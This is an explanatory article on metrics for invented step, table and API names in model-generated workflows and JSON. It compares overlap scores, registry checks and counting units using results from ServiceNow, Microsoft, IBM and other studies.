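# Measuring Invented Elements in Generated Workflows, JSON and Other Structured Outputs

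## What an invented element is, and why a reference answer cannot reveal it

A structured output is text from a language model that must follow a fixed format a program can read. Common formats are JSON, which stores data as named fields with values; SQL, the language of database queries; and API calls, the requests one program sends to another. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* gives a typical example, in which a model reads an email from a prospective customer and returns a record with his name, address, the plan he wants and whether he asked for a demo. Other systems use the same technique to build workflows, series of steps that software runs automatically.

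Suppose someone on an office automation platform types "Look up incident INC0042 and post its status to #it-support on Slack" (Slack is a workplace messaging service). A model might return this:

```json
{
  "steps": [
    {"name": "look_up_record",
     "inputs": {"table": "incident", "number": "INC0042"}},
    {"name": "send_slack_message",
     "inputs": {"channel": "#it-support"}}
  ]
}
```

An element is a countable part of such an output: a step name, table name, tool name, parameter, package name or field value. A registry is the list of names that exist in the target system. An invented element is a name that did not exist in the target system when the model generated it, or a value that the source does not support. Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024) built a workflow generator at the software company ServiceNow. In *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented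 Generation*, they use "hallucination" only for invented names, meaning generated steps or tables that do not exist.

"Hallucination" is the usual word for an invented element, but its meaning varies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on factual questions might not. The paper proposes first naming the reference world, meaning the document, database or program state that settles what is true, and then marking each claim true, false or unknown against it. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to press "Submit" on a payment form whose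 only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and the agent clicks an invented button, `submit-btn`. If the agent had read the page correctly and still pressed the wrong button, that would have been a planning error, which requires different fixes.

Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations, not unknown ones. That seems too lenient for values meant to be copied from a source. If an email contains no phone number and the model fills in the phone field anyway, it has invented the number, even if nobody can show that the number is wrong.

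### Four questions about one output

An evaluator can check whether the workflow above parses and fits the required format, whether its names exist, whether the request or source supports its content, and whether it does the job. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the next.

Producing output that parses is close to a solved problem. A schema is a formal description of the fields and types an output must have. During generation, constrained decoding blocks every token (a word or fragment of a word) that would break a given schema, grammar or list of names. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested this method on five small models and 14 tasks. All five models produced schema-valid output on every task with constrained decoding, while four of them did so on only 79% to 93% of the tasks without it. Some of the valid outputs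 still had errors in their content. On a task that called for a web search and an email, the smallest model made only the search call, which the schema allowed. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

The same technique can block invented names if someone supplies the real ones. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation, a model will not produce an invalid value for an "enum", which is a closed list of permitted values. A platform that put its whole registry into such a list would get no invented step names. However, ServiceNow has tens of thousands of possible steps, and each customer can add more. A more basic limit, which Béchard and Marquez Ayala point out, is that a grammar can ensure that the steps exist but adds no knowledge of which steps the workflow needs. A model that cannot make up a name has to write a real one, which may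 be the wrong one, so the invention rate can fall to zero while just as many workflows fail.

Support matters most for values, because a registry can check names but not values. It can confirm that the platform has a table called `incident`. But incident `INC0042` may exist and still be wrong if the user asked about a different incident. Likewise, a channel called `#it-urgent` could be real when the request named `#it-support`. To check a value, the evaluator has to go back to the request, email or document it should have come from. A response can also be valid JSON and still contain errors. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed the JSON check 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its responses were perfect.

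The file alone cannot show whether the workflow does what the user wanted. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of the automation platform n8n, treats a workflow's JSON as evidence of its design, not as proof that it runs correctly. In *CHATDIFY*, Fan and Ma (2026) measured how much one misses by reading only the file. Their system writes workflows for Dify, a platform for building applications on language models, and repairs them over several rounds. Its static checks inspect the format, the graph of steps and the references between steps. Its dynamic checks run the workflow in a sandbox and ask a language model whether the result fits the request. Without the dynamic checks, the number of successes on 100 tasks fell from 96 to 73 with one model and from 75 to 44 with another. Without the static checks, it fell by only 3 and 8. The same model wrote and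 judged the workflows, both during repair and in the final scoring, so the absolute success rates may be too high.

### What exact match and set overlap compute

Most evaluations start with a reference answer rather than these questions. They measure how close the model's output is to the one an annotator recorded as correct for the request. The annotator usually records only one answer, although several would be acceptable.

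Exact match is the strictest comparison. For an output $y$ and a reference answer $r$,

$$\text{EM}(y,r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Evaluators apply exact match to the whole output or to a named part, such as the list of steps. It fails outputs over trivial differences. Chavan found that plain exact match marked "TechCorp Inc" wrong because the expected value, "TechCorp Inc.", ended with a full stop. Ignoring case, spacing and punctuation removed 10 such false failures and left 13 real ones. This cleaning does not help when two different answers are both right, which is common. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Gorilla* that a request to classify an image has more than 40 suitable models to choose from.

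Set overlap is more forgiving. It gives credit for shared elements and ignores their order. Let $G$ be the set of elements the model generated and $R$ the set in the reference answer. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|G\cap R|}{|G|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|G\cap R|}{|R|},$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2|G\cap R|}{|G|+|R|},\qquad J=\frac{|G\cap R|}{|G\cup R|}.$$

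Precision is the share of generated elements that the reference answer contains, and recall is the share of the reference answer that the model produced. F1 is their harmonic mean. Stanford NLP's online textbook on information retrieval explains that an ordinary average would be a poor choice because a search engine that returns every document has a recall of 1, and therefore an average of at least 50%, however useless the results. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The Jaccard similarity, $J$, equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$ for any single output, so reporting both $J$ and F1 adds little.

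Overlap ignores order, so a workflow that posts the status before looking it up gets a perfect score. This is a known drawback of the method, but its handling of unfamiliar names is a more serious problem.

### Three outputs with the same score

Suppose the reference answer is the two step names in the workflow above, `look_up_record` and `send_slack_message`. Three models each match the first step but not the second. One writes `post_teams_message`, which exists but posts to Microsoft Teams instead of Slack. Another writes `post_to_slack`, which does not exist on this platform. The third writes `notify_helpdesk`, a step this customer's staff built to post to `#it-support` on Slack.

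In every case, the output and the reference answer have two elements each and share one, so together they contain three distinct elements. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 1/2, and the Jaccard similarity is 1/3.

| Second step | Exact match | Jaccard | F1 | In the customer's registry? | Does the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) `post_teams_message` | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Yes | No |
| (b) `post_to_slack` | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | No | No |
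| (c) `notify_helpdesk` | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |

The scores cannot differ, because the only fact the formulas use about the second step is that it is not in the reference answer. A workflow that stops after `look_up_record` and never sends a message even scores higher than the one that does the job, with a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3.

Low overlap with a reference answer therefore does not show that an output contains invented elements. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), an overview of the field, describes metrics that compare the facts in an output with those in "the source or reference", and takes low precision to mean that the model hallucinated. That inference is reasonable when the comparison is with a complete source, but not when it is with a single reference answer. In the table, three outputs have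 a precision of 1/2, but only one of them contains an invented element.

High overlap with a reference answer does not rule out invented elements either. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, compared two machine captions of a photograph of a woman on a cell phone. The caption that put her on a bench that was not there scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to captions written by people. The caption without the bench scored 0.54.

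Looking up each name in the customer's registry immediately shows that `post_to_slack` does not exist. The lookup cannot distinguish the Teams step from the helpdesk step, because both exist. To tell them apart, someone has to run the two workflows and see where the message arrives, or ask a person who knows what `notify_helpdesk` does. Patil and colleagues made a similar distinction for API calls, between an imagined tool and a real one used wrongly. Models also choose real but wrong steps in practice. In one of Béchard and Marquez Ayala's examples, the component that suggests step names failed to offer `send_slack_message`, and the model used the generic `send_notification`, which was not what the user expected.

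### Three senses of "unseen"

An element is valid but unseen if it is real and usable but missing from some list. There are three such lists, and the right response depends on which one the element is missing from.

A valid element may be missing from the reference answer. For example, `notify_helpdesk` is missing because the annotator wrote another way to send the message. More reference answers would help, but nobody can list every acceptable workflow.

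A valid element may be absent from the training data. Béchard and Marquez Ayala tested their system on workflows that real users had built in five other deployments, where between 7% and 76% of the steps did not occur in the training set. A model may struggle with unfamiliar steps, but a name's absence from the training data is not evidence that it is invented. A familiar name can also be invented. `send_slack_message` may occur thousands of times in the training data and still be an invention on a platform whose administrator never installed the Slack steps.

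The element may also be missing from the registry snapshot, the evaluator's copy of the registry from one date. This is the dangerous case, because the registry check itself gives the wrong result. If the snapshot holds only the vendor's default steps, `notify_helpdesk` fails the check just as `post_to_slack` does. Snapshots can leave out most of what exists. The database behind *Gorilla* covered 925 of about 203,681 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, so a correct call to nearly any of the others would match nothing in it. Rohrbach and colleagues had the same problem with photographs. Their object labels included "dining table", but people also write "table" for a coffee table, which nobody had labelled. People's captions also left out objects in plain view. Using either the labels or the captions alone produced higher, and in practice incorrect, hallucination rates,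 so they combined the two.

A snapshot taken too late can also miss inventions. If a model makes up a step called `post_to_slack` and someone adds a step with that name a month later, a snapshot taken after that will list it, and the invention won't be counted. Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded and versioned reference source, which for a registry means recording whose copy it is and when the evaluator took it.

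### What to count

Even with a perfect registry, "the hallucination rate" can mean several different numbers. Suppose a model writes ten workflows of four steps each, and the 40 step mentions use 16 distinct names. Two of the names are invented. `post_to_slack` appears once in each of three workflows, and `get_ticket_owner` appears once, in one of those three.

| Unit | What it is a share of | Count | Rate |
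|---|---|---|---|
| Mention-level | All generated elements | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Name-level | Distinct generated names | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Output-level | Whole outputs | 3 of 10 | 30% |

All three rates are correct. Someone who needs a workflow that runs will care about the output-level rate, because one missing step can be enough to stop it. The name-level rate shows how varied the inventions are, and it tends to be higher than the mention-level rate when a few common, real names make up most of the mentions. For the workflows from other deployments, Béchard and Marquez Ayala report that, on average, under 2% of the steps in a workflow were invented, but 3% to 13% of the distinct step names were invented.

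Rohrbach and colleagues published both mention-level and output-level rates in 2018. The caption with the bench mentions three objects, one of them invented, so it scores 1/3 at the mention level and 1 at the output level.

Output-level rates also grow with length. If each element has the same independent chance $p$ of being an invention, an output with $n$ elements contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p=2\%$, that is about 8% for four elements and 33% for twenty. Two systems with the same $p$ can therefore have very different output-level rates if one writes longer workflows.

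A hallucination rate also needs a stated denominator. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark on product information with missing or conflicting evidence, counts each output with a violation once, however many violations it contains. It excludes outputs that do not fit the schema from the denominator instead of counting them as free of hallucination. This is defensible, but a model that produces invalid outputs on the hardest inputs can end up with a lower rate than one that answers them all. *EviBench* therefore reports the share of schema-valid outputs next to the hallucination rate. It also does not treat every wrong option as a hallucination, for much the same reason that choosing Teams over Slack is a mistake and not an invention.

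## ServiceNow's workflow generator: counting steps and tables that do not exist

Béchard and Marquez Ayala built their generator for people who know what they want to automate but not how to build a workflow on ServiceNow's platform. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the system returns a workflow as JSON. Their results are a good test of the metrics because they include both overlap with a reference answer and the share of invented names for ten combinations of model and set-up. The language models all date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date.

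The generator uses a small model, called a retriever, to find steps and database tables that might suit the request. A larger language model then writes the workflow with those suggestions in its prompt. The retriever converts every step, table and request into a vector, a list of numbers that places related texts close together, and returns the entries closest to the request. Before training on this task, the retriever's top 15 suggestions covered only 42.5% of the steps that the workflows needed, and its top ten covered 17% of the tables. Training on pairs of requests and matching entries raised these figures to 74.3% and 76.6%.

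To generate the workflows, ServiceNow's researchers trained four sizes of StarCoderBase, a family of open code models, on 2,867 examples. They put suggestions into the training prompts too, always including every step and table in the answer except the most common steps, which they expected the model to memorise. After training, all the models wrote valid JSON in the expected schema.

### What the team measured

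A workflow often has a trigger, an event that starts it, such as a new record in the `incident` table. Trigger Exact Match measures whether the generated trigger is identical to the expected one, including any table name.

Bag of Steps measures how much the generated steps overlap with the expected steps, ignoring order. The paper gives no formula for it. *StarFlow* (Bechard, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later ServiceNow project on turning sketches into workflows, uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components the two workflows share divided by the number that appear in either, and calls it "akin to" the 2024 metric. Jaccard is therefore a reasonable guess for Bag of Steps, but F1 would fit the 2024 description just as well.

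Hallucinated Steps and Hallucinated Tables are the percentages, per workflow, of generated steps and tables that do not exist. Averaging these percentages over workflows gives short workflows as much weight as long ones. For example, if a two-step workflow contains one invented step and an eight-step workflow contains none, the average of their rates is 25%, although only 10% of all ten steps are invented.

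The main test set has 157 requests, which expert users typed while pretending to use the product. Only 60 of them call for a table, so one invented table changes the invented-table rate by about 1.7 percentage points. That rate was 1.6% for the largest StarCoderBase model and 3.0% for the 3B model (3 billion parameters), a difference of roughly one table. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

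### Fewer inventions, same overlap

The team trained each size of StarCoderBase with and without the retriever's suggestions.

| Model | Bag of Steps, without → with retriever | Hallucinated Steps | Hallucinated Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.645 → 0.619 | 0.157 → 0.072 | 0.192 → 0.044 |
| 3B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 0.140 → 0.017 | 0.214 → 0.030 |
| 7B | 0.669 → 0.672 | 0.137 → 0.019 | 0.206 → 0.042 |
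| 15.5B | 0.662 → 0.667 | 0.160 → 0.040 | 0.194 → 0.016 |

With the retriever, invented steps fell by a factor of seven and invented tables by a factor of five for the 7B model, which the authors judged the best compromise between size and quality. Its Bag of Steps score rose by only 0.003. For the 1B model, the share of invented steps more than halved, but Bag of Steps fell by 0.026. Judged by that score alone, the retriever would seem to have done nothing for the 7B model and harmed the 1B model. A drop of 0.026 on 157 requests could be noise, but the score still doesn't reflect the reduction in invented steps.

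Bag of Steps does not include tables, so replacing an invented table with a real one does not change the score. An invented step can never match the reference answer, but replacing it with a real step raises the score only if that step is in the annotator's reference answer. For example, replacing a made-up Slack step with a real Teams step leaves the score unchanged if the reference has no Teams step.

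A rough calculation suggests that this happened often, assuming that generated and expected workflows are equally long and that Bag of Steps is the share of steps they have in common. If the 7B model had replaced every invented step it avoided with an expected one, its score would have risen from 0.669 to about 0.79 (or about 0.85 if Bag of Steps is Jaccard similarity). The actual score was 0.672. So either most of the replacements were real steps that the reference answer lacks, or the model lost about as many correct steps elsewhere as it gained. Some of those replacements may have been good alternatives, but we can't tell from the averages.

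Models with the same overlap score can also differ in how often they invent tables. Two other 7B models trained with the retriever, CodeLlama and Mistral, both scored 0.617 on Bag of Steps, but CodeLlama's rate of invented tables was 10.8%, against 4.5% for Mistral. Trigger Exact Match checks table names, but it is also a poor measure of invented tables. For the 1B model, it rose only from 0.580 to 0.591 as invented tables fell by three quarters, because a trigger fails whether its table is invented or is real but wrong.

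The same problem appears in the workflow where the model wrote `send_notification` because the retriever had not suggested `send_slack_message`. Since `send_notification` exists, it does not count as an invention. If the rest of the four-step workflow matched the reference, its overlap was 3/4 by F1 or 3/5 by Jaccard. A made-up Slack step would have produced the same overlap but an invention rate of 25%.

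The ServiceNow team's product warns users about generated steps that do not exist and urges them to fix these before continuing. This warning cannot flag `send_notification`, so users have to notice that mistake themselves.

A team at IBM (Duesterwald, Huo and colleagues, 2025) has since used the same kind of count in *FLOW-BENCH*. They define the hallucination rate as the fraction of generated activities (their word for steps) that are not in the catalogue. Their benchmark has 101 tests, built from workflow templates on IBM App Connect and Zapier. With their weakest retriever, which compares spelling rather than meaning, raising the number of suggestions from 10 to 50 increased exact matches from 50 to 61, but also raised the hallucination rate from 4.7% to 6.2%. A workflow that exactly matches its reference contains no invented activities, so the inventions were all in the other workflows,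 which got worse even though their number fell from 51 to 40.

Duesterwald and colleagues also write that their best retriever hallucinated least with 50 suggestions, but they report rates of 1.0% with 50 and 0.7% with 10. That gap may be a single activity across the 101 short workflows, but it shows how easily a reader can assume that the set-up with the best match score also invents least.

### A low invention rate from a worse generator

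The invention rate can be misleading too. Béchard and Marquez Ayala tested the 7B model on 1,132 workflows from five other installations of the platform, with and without the retriever's suggestions. This model had been trained with suggestions, unlike the models without a retriever in the earlier comparison.

| Average over five deployments | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
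| Trigger Exact Match | 0.647 | 0.544 |
| Bag of Steps | 0.714 | 0.629 |
| Hallucinated Steps | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Hallucinated Tables | 0.066 | 0.428 |

Removing the suggestions barely changed the number of invented steps, but every other measure got much worse. The authors examined the outputs and found that the model had become conservative and kept to steps from its training data. This is probably because every uncommon step in its training answers had also appeared among the suggestions, so it had no examples of writing an uncommon step that had not been suggested.

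A generator can easily fall back on common steps on this platform. Bechard and Marquez Ayala (2025), in *Multi-task retriever fine-tuning for domain-specific and efficient RAG*, count close to 5,000 different steps in their data, of which around 20 are the most heavily used. Looking up a record, for example, appears in a great many workflows. A generator that answered every request with `look_up_records` would be useless, but its invention rate would be zero.

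Table names showed the opposite pattern, with the model inventing 43% of them once the suggestions were gone. The paper describes the model as more creative with tables. One likely reason is that tables have no equivalent of `send_notification`, a generic choice that fits many requests. If a trigger needs a table, the model has to name a specific one, and a plausible guess based on the words of the request is often wrong.

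In the average rate for tables, each deployment is weighted by its number of workflows, but only 219 of the 1,132 workflows call for a table. In the deployment with 353 workflows, only 26 do. Weighting by expected tables would be more appropriate, and would lower the rate with suggestions from 6.6% to about 5.8%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

An evaluator can catch an overly cautious generator by counting how many different real names it produces. *Knowledge-Centric Agents for Workflow Generation in ComfyUI* (2026) does something close to this for ComfyUI, a tool in which people build workflows by connecting nodes. The paper treats a node as valid if it has a registered type, is non-empty and is linked to others, and then measures the diversity of valid node types. A model could raise its diversity score by adding irrelevant nodes, so an evaluator also needs to check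 whether the workflow does the job. In the ComfyUI study, people ran every workflow and inspected the result.

### Distinct names

An appendix to the 2024 paper shows how many distinct step names the model wrote for each deployment and what percentage of them were invented. The approximate counts in brackets are calculated from those two figures.

| Deployment | Distinct names, without suggestions | Invented | Distinct names, with suggestions | Invented |
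|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 40% (21) | 100 | 13% (13) |
| 2 | 38 | 34% (13) | 96 | 13% (12) |
| 3 | 122 | 37% (45) | 269 | 9% (24) |
| 4 | 20 | 5% (1) | 32 | 9% (3) |
| 5 | 88 | 17% (15) | 151 | 3% (5) |

The model's caution is plain here. Without suggestions, the number of distinct names fell by between 38% and 60%, depending on the deployment.

Even with suggestions, 13% of the distinct names in the first two deployments were invented, although the average rate of invented steps across all five deployments was under 2%. In the first deployment, 6.3% of steps per workflow were invented, compared with 0.5% in the fifth.

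Name-level rates can also be misleading. In the second deployment, the share of invented names rose from 13% to 34% when the suggestions disappeared, although the model invented about a dozen names in both runs. The share rose because the number of real names fell from about 84 to 25. Reporting the counts along with the percentages avoids this confusion.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the model relied "only" on steps from training, since up to 40% of its distinct names were counted as invented. Either the model sometimes made names up, or some of the names belonged to steps that existed in ServiceNow's internal deployments but not in the customer's.

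### Whose registry?

The second deployment is the hardest to evaluate, because 76% of its steps do not occur in the training set. An evaluator who used the training steps as the registry would mark most of a perfect workflow as invented. With suggestions, the model's rate of invented steps on this deployment was 2.0%.

The paper does not say which list the authors checked names against. But they stress that each deployment needs its own index, and a check against the training steps could hardly have produced 2.0% on workflows like these. An index of the customer's own steps allows a valid step to be counted as valid whether or not it appeared in the training data. The retriever can also suggest steps from this index, so the same list helps to prevent invented steps and to count them.

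An evaluator's list of available steps has to be recent. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring flow generation* (2025), the documentation for the feature's current version, the platform refreshes its list of common and recently published actions every hour. An evaluator's copy from last month could lack steps that were on the generator's list.

The documentation also says that when no step fits a request, the generator inserts a placeholder, which is an empty step with a note of what the user asked for. The user must replace or delete it before activating the workflow. This is much better for the user than a made-up step, but Bag of Steps would penalise both equally because neither is in the reference answer. An invention count would not include the placeholder unless the evaluator forgot to add placeholders to the registry. It makes sense to count placeholders separately, because a generator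 could otherwise reach zero inventions by filling its workflows with them.

Similarly, some workflows in *FLOW-BENCH* include user tasks, such as a manager's approval, which a person carries out and which have no API. Duesterwald and colleagues created more of these by removing the API that matched a step, so that the correct answer became a step missing from the catalogue. A hallucination count has to exempt user tasks, or it will penalise correct workflows.

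### Flow Similarity

The ServiceNow team's next metric, Flow Similarity, addressed a different weakness of Bag of Steps, which does not account for order and structure. *Generating a Low-code Complete Workflow via Task Decomposition and RAG* (2024) introduced the metric, and *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) tested it against human judgement. By then the generator worked in two stages. It first wrote an outline of the steps, then filled in each step's inputs, such as tables, columns and values.

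Flow Similarity treats a workflow as a tree, with steps as branches and their inputs as smaller branches. It then computes the tree edit distance, which Paaßen (2018), in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, defines as the minimum number of deletions, insertions and replacements of nodes that turn one tree into another. For a generated workflow $F$ and a reference $F_r$, Bechard and colleagues write the score as

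$$\text{FlowSim}(F,F_r)=1-\frac{\text{TED}(F,F_r)}{|F|+|F_r|},$$

where TED is the tree edit distance and the bars denote the number of nodes. Their version gives changes to actions more weight than changes to inputs.

For a request to look up an incident and post its status to Slack, a simplified reference tree has three nodes: a root, `look_up_record` and `send_slack_message`. If every edit counts as 1, the scores are as follows.

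| Generated workflow | Edits needed | Flow Similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second step is `post_teams_message`, `post_to_slack` or `notify_helpdesk` | 1 replacement | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Stops after `look_up_record` | 1 insertion | 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Both expected steps, in the wrong order | 2 replacements | 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 | 1.00 |

Flow Similarity penalizes the wrong order, which F1 does not. Unlike F1, it also doesn't rank the workflow that stops early above the one that does the job with `notify_helpdesk`. But it still gives the same score to the wrong real step, the invented step and the valid alternative, because the formula doesn't check whether a name exists.

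To check the Flow Similarity metric, Marquez Ayala and colleagues randomly selected 30 of the 108 requests in their test set and generated workflows with their own trained model. Domain experts in the company's quality engineering department rated each workflow from 0 to 10. The Pearson correlation between the ratings and Flow Similarity was 0.78 for outlines alone and for outlines with inputs. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.83 for outlines alone and 0.76 with inputs.

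This is decent evidence that the metric separates good workflows from bad ones, though with 30 samples the 95% interval around 0.78 runs from about 0.58 to 0.89. It is weak evidence about inventions, because a metric can track overall quality well and still score every valid alternative wrongly if those are rare in the sample. All 30 workflows also came from one model, so the test provides little evidence about whether Flow Similarity ranks different models fairly.

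The paper acknowledges three limits in its evaluation. The evaluation compares each output with one reference workflow, although several versions may satisfy the request. It requires input strings to match exactly. The metric also ignores broken structure, such as an ELSE with no IF before it.

The paper reports the percentage of workflows with structure errors separately. On the test set, about 17% of GPT-4o's workflows had one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost level before these workflows were scored as zero, but GPT-4o fell well behind afterward.

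For the other two limits, they suggest adding reference workflows and comparing input strings by meaning. More references would help with valid alternatives. With a reference that uses `notify_helpdesk`, that workflow would score 1, but the Teams step and the invented Slack step would still be tied. Comparing strings by meaning suits message text, where "INC0042 is resolved" and "Status of INC0042: resolved" are equally good. It is risky for identifiers, because a model that compares meanings would rate INC0042 and INC0043 as almost the same, even though they are different incidents.

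The 2025 paper reports Flow Similarity and structure errors but not the rate of invented steps or tables, the measure that improved most clearly in 2024. In a test of the retriever, the suggestions were made to include every expected step, and outline scores rose by only 1.3 to 4.2 points out of 100, depending on the model. The paper concludes that most errors came from the language models, not from missing suggestions. The scores can't show how many of the remaining errors were inventions.

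In *StarFlow*, GPT-4o's Flow Similarity on the sketches was above 0.7 whether or not the score included inputs, but its Component Match was only 0.317. Bechard and colleagues explain that a model without access to the platform's names has to guess them. If it writes `create_user` where the platform has `create_a_user`, the component scores zero. Many of GPT-4o's wrong components may therefore have been invented ones with nearly the right name, but others may have been real components that the reference lacks, and neither metric distinguishes the two.

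The newest measure of this type, from *A Metric for Semantic Graph Matching of No-Code Workflows* (Matejczyk and Aparício, 2026), compares workflows as graphs. It pairs up the nodes of two n8n workflows to give the lowest total penalty, then adds penalties for differing node types, parameters and connections. Replacing a node type with a related one adds a smaller penalty than replacing it with an unrelated one. The penalties depend partly on a fixed hierarchy of types, taken from one version of n8n's registry. That registry lacked 72 of the 469 node types in the paper's collection of public workflows, and Matejczyk and Aparício attached these directly to the root of the hierarchy.

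This treatment keeps the distance well defined, but it can favour the wrong answer. Suppose the reference uses a Slack step, the Teams step sits next to it at the lowest level of the hierarchy, and `notify_helpdesk`, a custom step that does the job, is missing from the registry. The hierarchy is three levels deep, so the path from Slack to Teams has two links and the path from Slack to a type attached at the root has four. On this part of the metric, the Teams step is twice as close to the reference as the custom step, even though it posts to the wrong service. An invented type would also attach at the root, so it would be as far from the reference as the custom step. Matejczyk and Aparício say their metric compares workflow files and does not replace running them, since different workflows can have the same effect.

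## Microsoft's automation flows: checking API names with a compiler

ServiceNow's overlap scores do not depend on whether a generated name exists, so the team had to report invented names separately. At Microsoft, Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024) built a check for invented names into their score in *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation*. They study flows, short programs that call one API after another to automate office work. A flow might post a message in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, whenever a new form appears.

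The flows in the dataset came from real users and involve about 700 public APIs. GPT-4 wrote a request to match each flow, and human judges verified the 1,000 requests in the test set. Because GPT-4 worked from the flow that serves as the expected answer, its requests probably allow fewer valid alternatives than a user's own wording would.

The study compares two ways to generate flows. One is a version of Codex, an OpenAI code model, that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on about 67,000 pairs of requests and flows. The other is GPT-4, given 5 or 20 similar examples retrieved for each request and sometimes descriptions of API functions. Both models are old, so their error rates don't describe current models, but the same scoring problems arise with any model.

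A compiler checks the syntax of each generated flow and looks up its function names and parameter keys in a database. A parameter key is the name of an input, such as `location`, not its value.

For a generated flow $A$ and a reference flow $B$, each reduced to its list of API calls, the similarity is

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{\text{LCS}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of calls that appears in both flows in the same order, with or without other calls in between. The failure rates are

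$$\text{unparsed}=\frac{\text{flows that do not parse}}{\text{all flows}},$$

$$\text{made-up APIs}=\frac{\text{flows with at least one made-up API name}}{\text{parsed flows}},$$

$$\text{made-up parameters}=\frac{\text{flows with at least one made-up parameter key}}{\text{parsed flows}}.$$

A flow that does not parse, or that contains a made-up API name, gets a similarity of 0 even if the formula gives a higher value. A made-up parameter key does not affect the similarity, although it can cause an error when the flow runs.

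### One made-up name sets the score to zero

In the paper's example, the user wants to post a message in a Teams channel when a new form is created. The reference flow has two calls, `CreateFormWebhook` and `PostMessageToConversation` (service prefixes omitted). The generated flow has both in the right order but adds `MyProfile_V2`, a real function that fetches the user's profile, between them. The longest common subsequence has two calls and the longer flow has three, so the similarity is 2/3.

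Suppose the model had written `GetFormOwner` in the middle, and no such function existed. The formula alone would still give 2/3, but the flow would score 0 because the compiler would not find the name in the database.

This rule breaks one of the ties in the earlier example, where the user wanted to look up an incident and post its status to Slack.

| Second step | F1 | Similarity with the zero rule |
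|---|---|---|
| `post_teams_message` (real, wrong service) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| `post_to_slack` (invented) | 1/2 | 0 |
| `notify_helpdesk` (real, does the job) | 1/2 | 1/2, or 0 if the database lacks it |

The invented step now scores lowest. The Teams step still ties with the helpdesk step if the database lists both.

Giving a flow zero for calling a nonexistent function is harsh but defensible, because the flow is invalid. But it rewards guessing. A five-call flow with four correct calls and one made-up call scores 0, while replacing the made-up call with any real one would raise the score to at least 0.8. The average score is also harder to interpret, because syntax errors, made-up names and poor choices of real functions all lower it.

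The same example shows why the compiler checks keys against a database instead of the reference flow. The generated Teams call includes a `location` key that the reference flow lacks, but Microsoft's documentation for the Teams connector lists `location` as a required key for posting a message in a chat or channel. A comparison with the reference flow would wrongly count this key as invented.

### What a count of flows leaves out

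The two rates for made-up names measure the share of flows with at least one such name, so a five-call flow with one made-up name counts the same as one with five. ServiceNow's Hallucinated Steps would put these flows at 20% and 100%. Cutting the made-up names in every bad flow from five to one would not change Microsoft's rates.

Like any output-level rate, these rise with length. Bassamzadeh and Methani limited flows to about five calls, which keeps this effect small for API names, but it is larger for parameters because one call can have several. Five calls with three parameter keys each contain 15 keys. If every name and key had an independent 2% chance of being made up, about 10% of such flows would contain a made-up API name and 26% would contain a made-up key. A higher rate for parameters than for API names therefore does not show that the model is worse at parameters.

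### Which flows belong in the denominator

Bassamzadeh and Methani write that they divide the number of flows with a made-up API name by "the total number of flows in the sample set", but their formula divides by the number of parsed flows only. *Plan with Code*, their 2024 follow-up paper, repeats the formula without that sentence, so they probably used the formula.

This affects the comparison between the retrieval systems and the fine-tuned model. The retrieval systems parsed a larger share of flows, by 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points, so the two sides' invention rates cover different sets of flows. The following numbers are made up to show the effect.

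| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flows requested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flows that parse | 800 | 900 |
| Parsed flows with a made-up API name | 40 | 60 |
| Made-up rate among parsed flows | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Made-up rate among all flows | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Flows that parse and have only real API names | 76% | 84% |

Suppose B generates the same 800 flows as A, plus 100 that A failed to write in valid syntax. B is at least as good as A on every request and produces 80 more flows with only real API names, but its invention rate is higher.

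Dividing by all flows does not fix this, because it counts A's 200 unparsed flows as free of made-up names when nobody checked them. On the 800 requests where both systems' flows parsed, their rates are equal. The last row of the table shows B's advantage.

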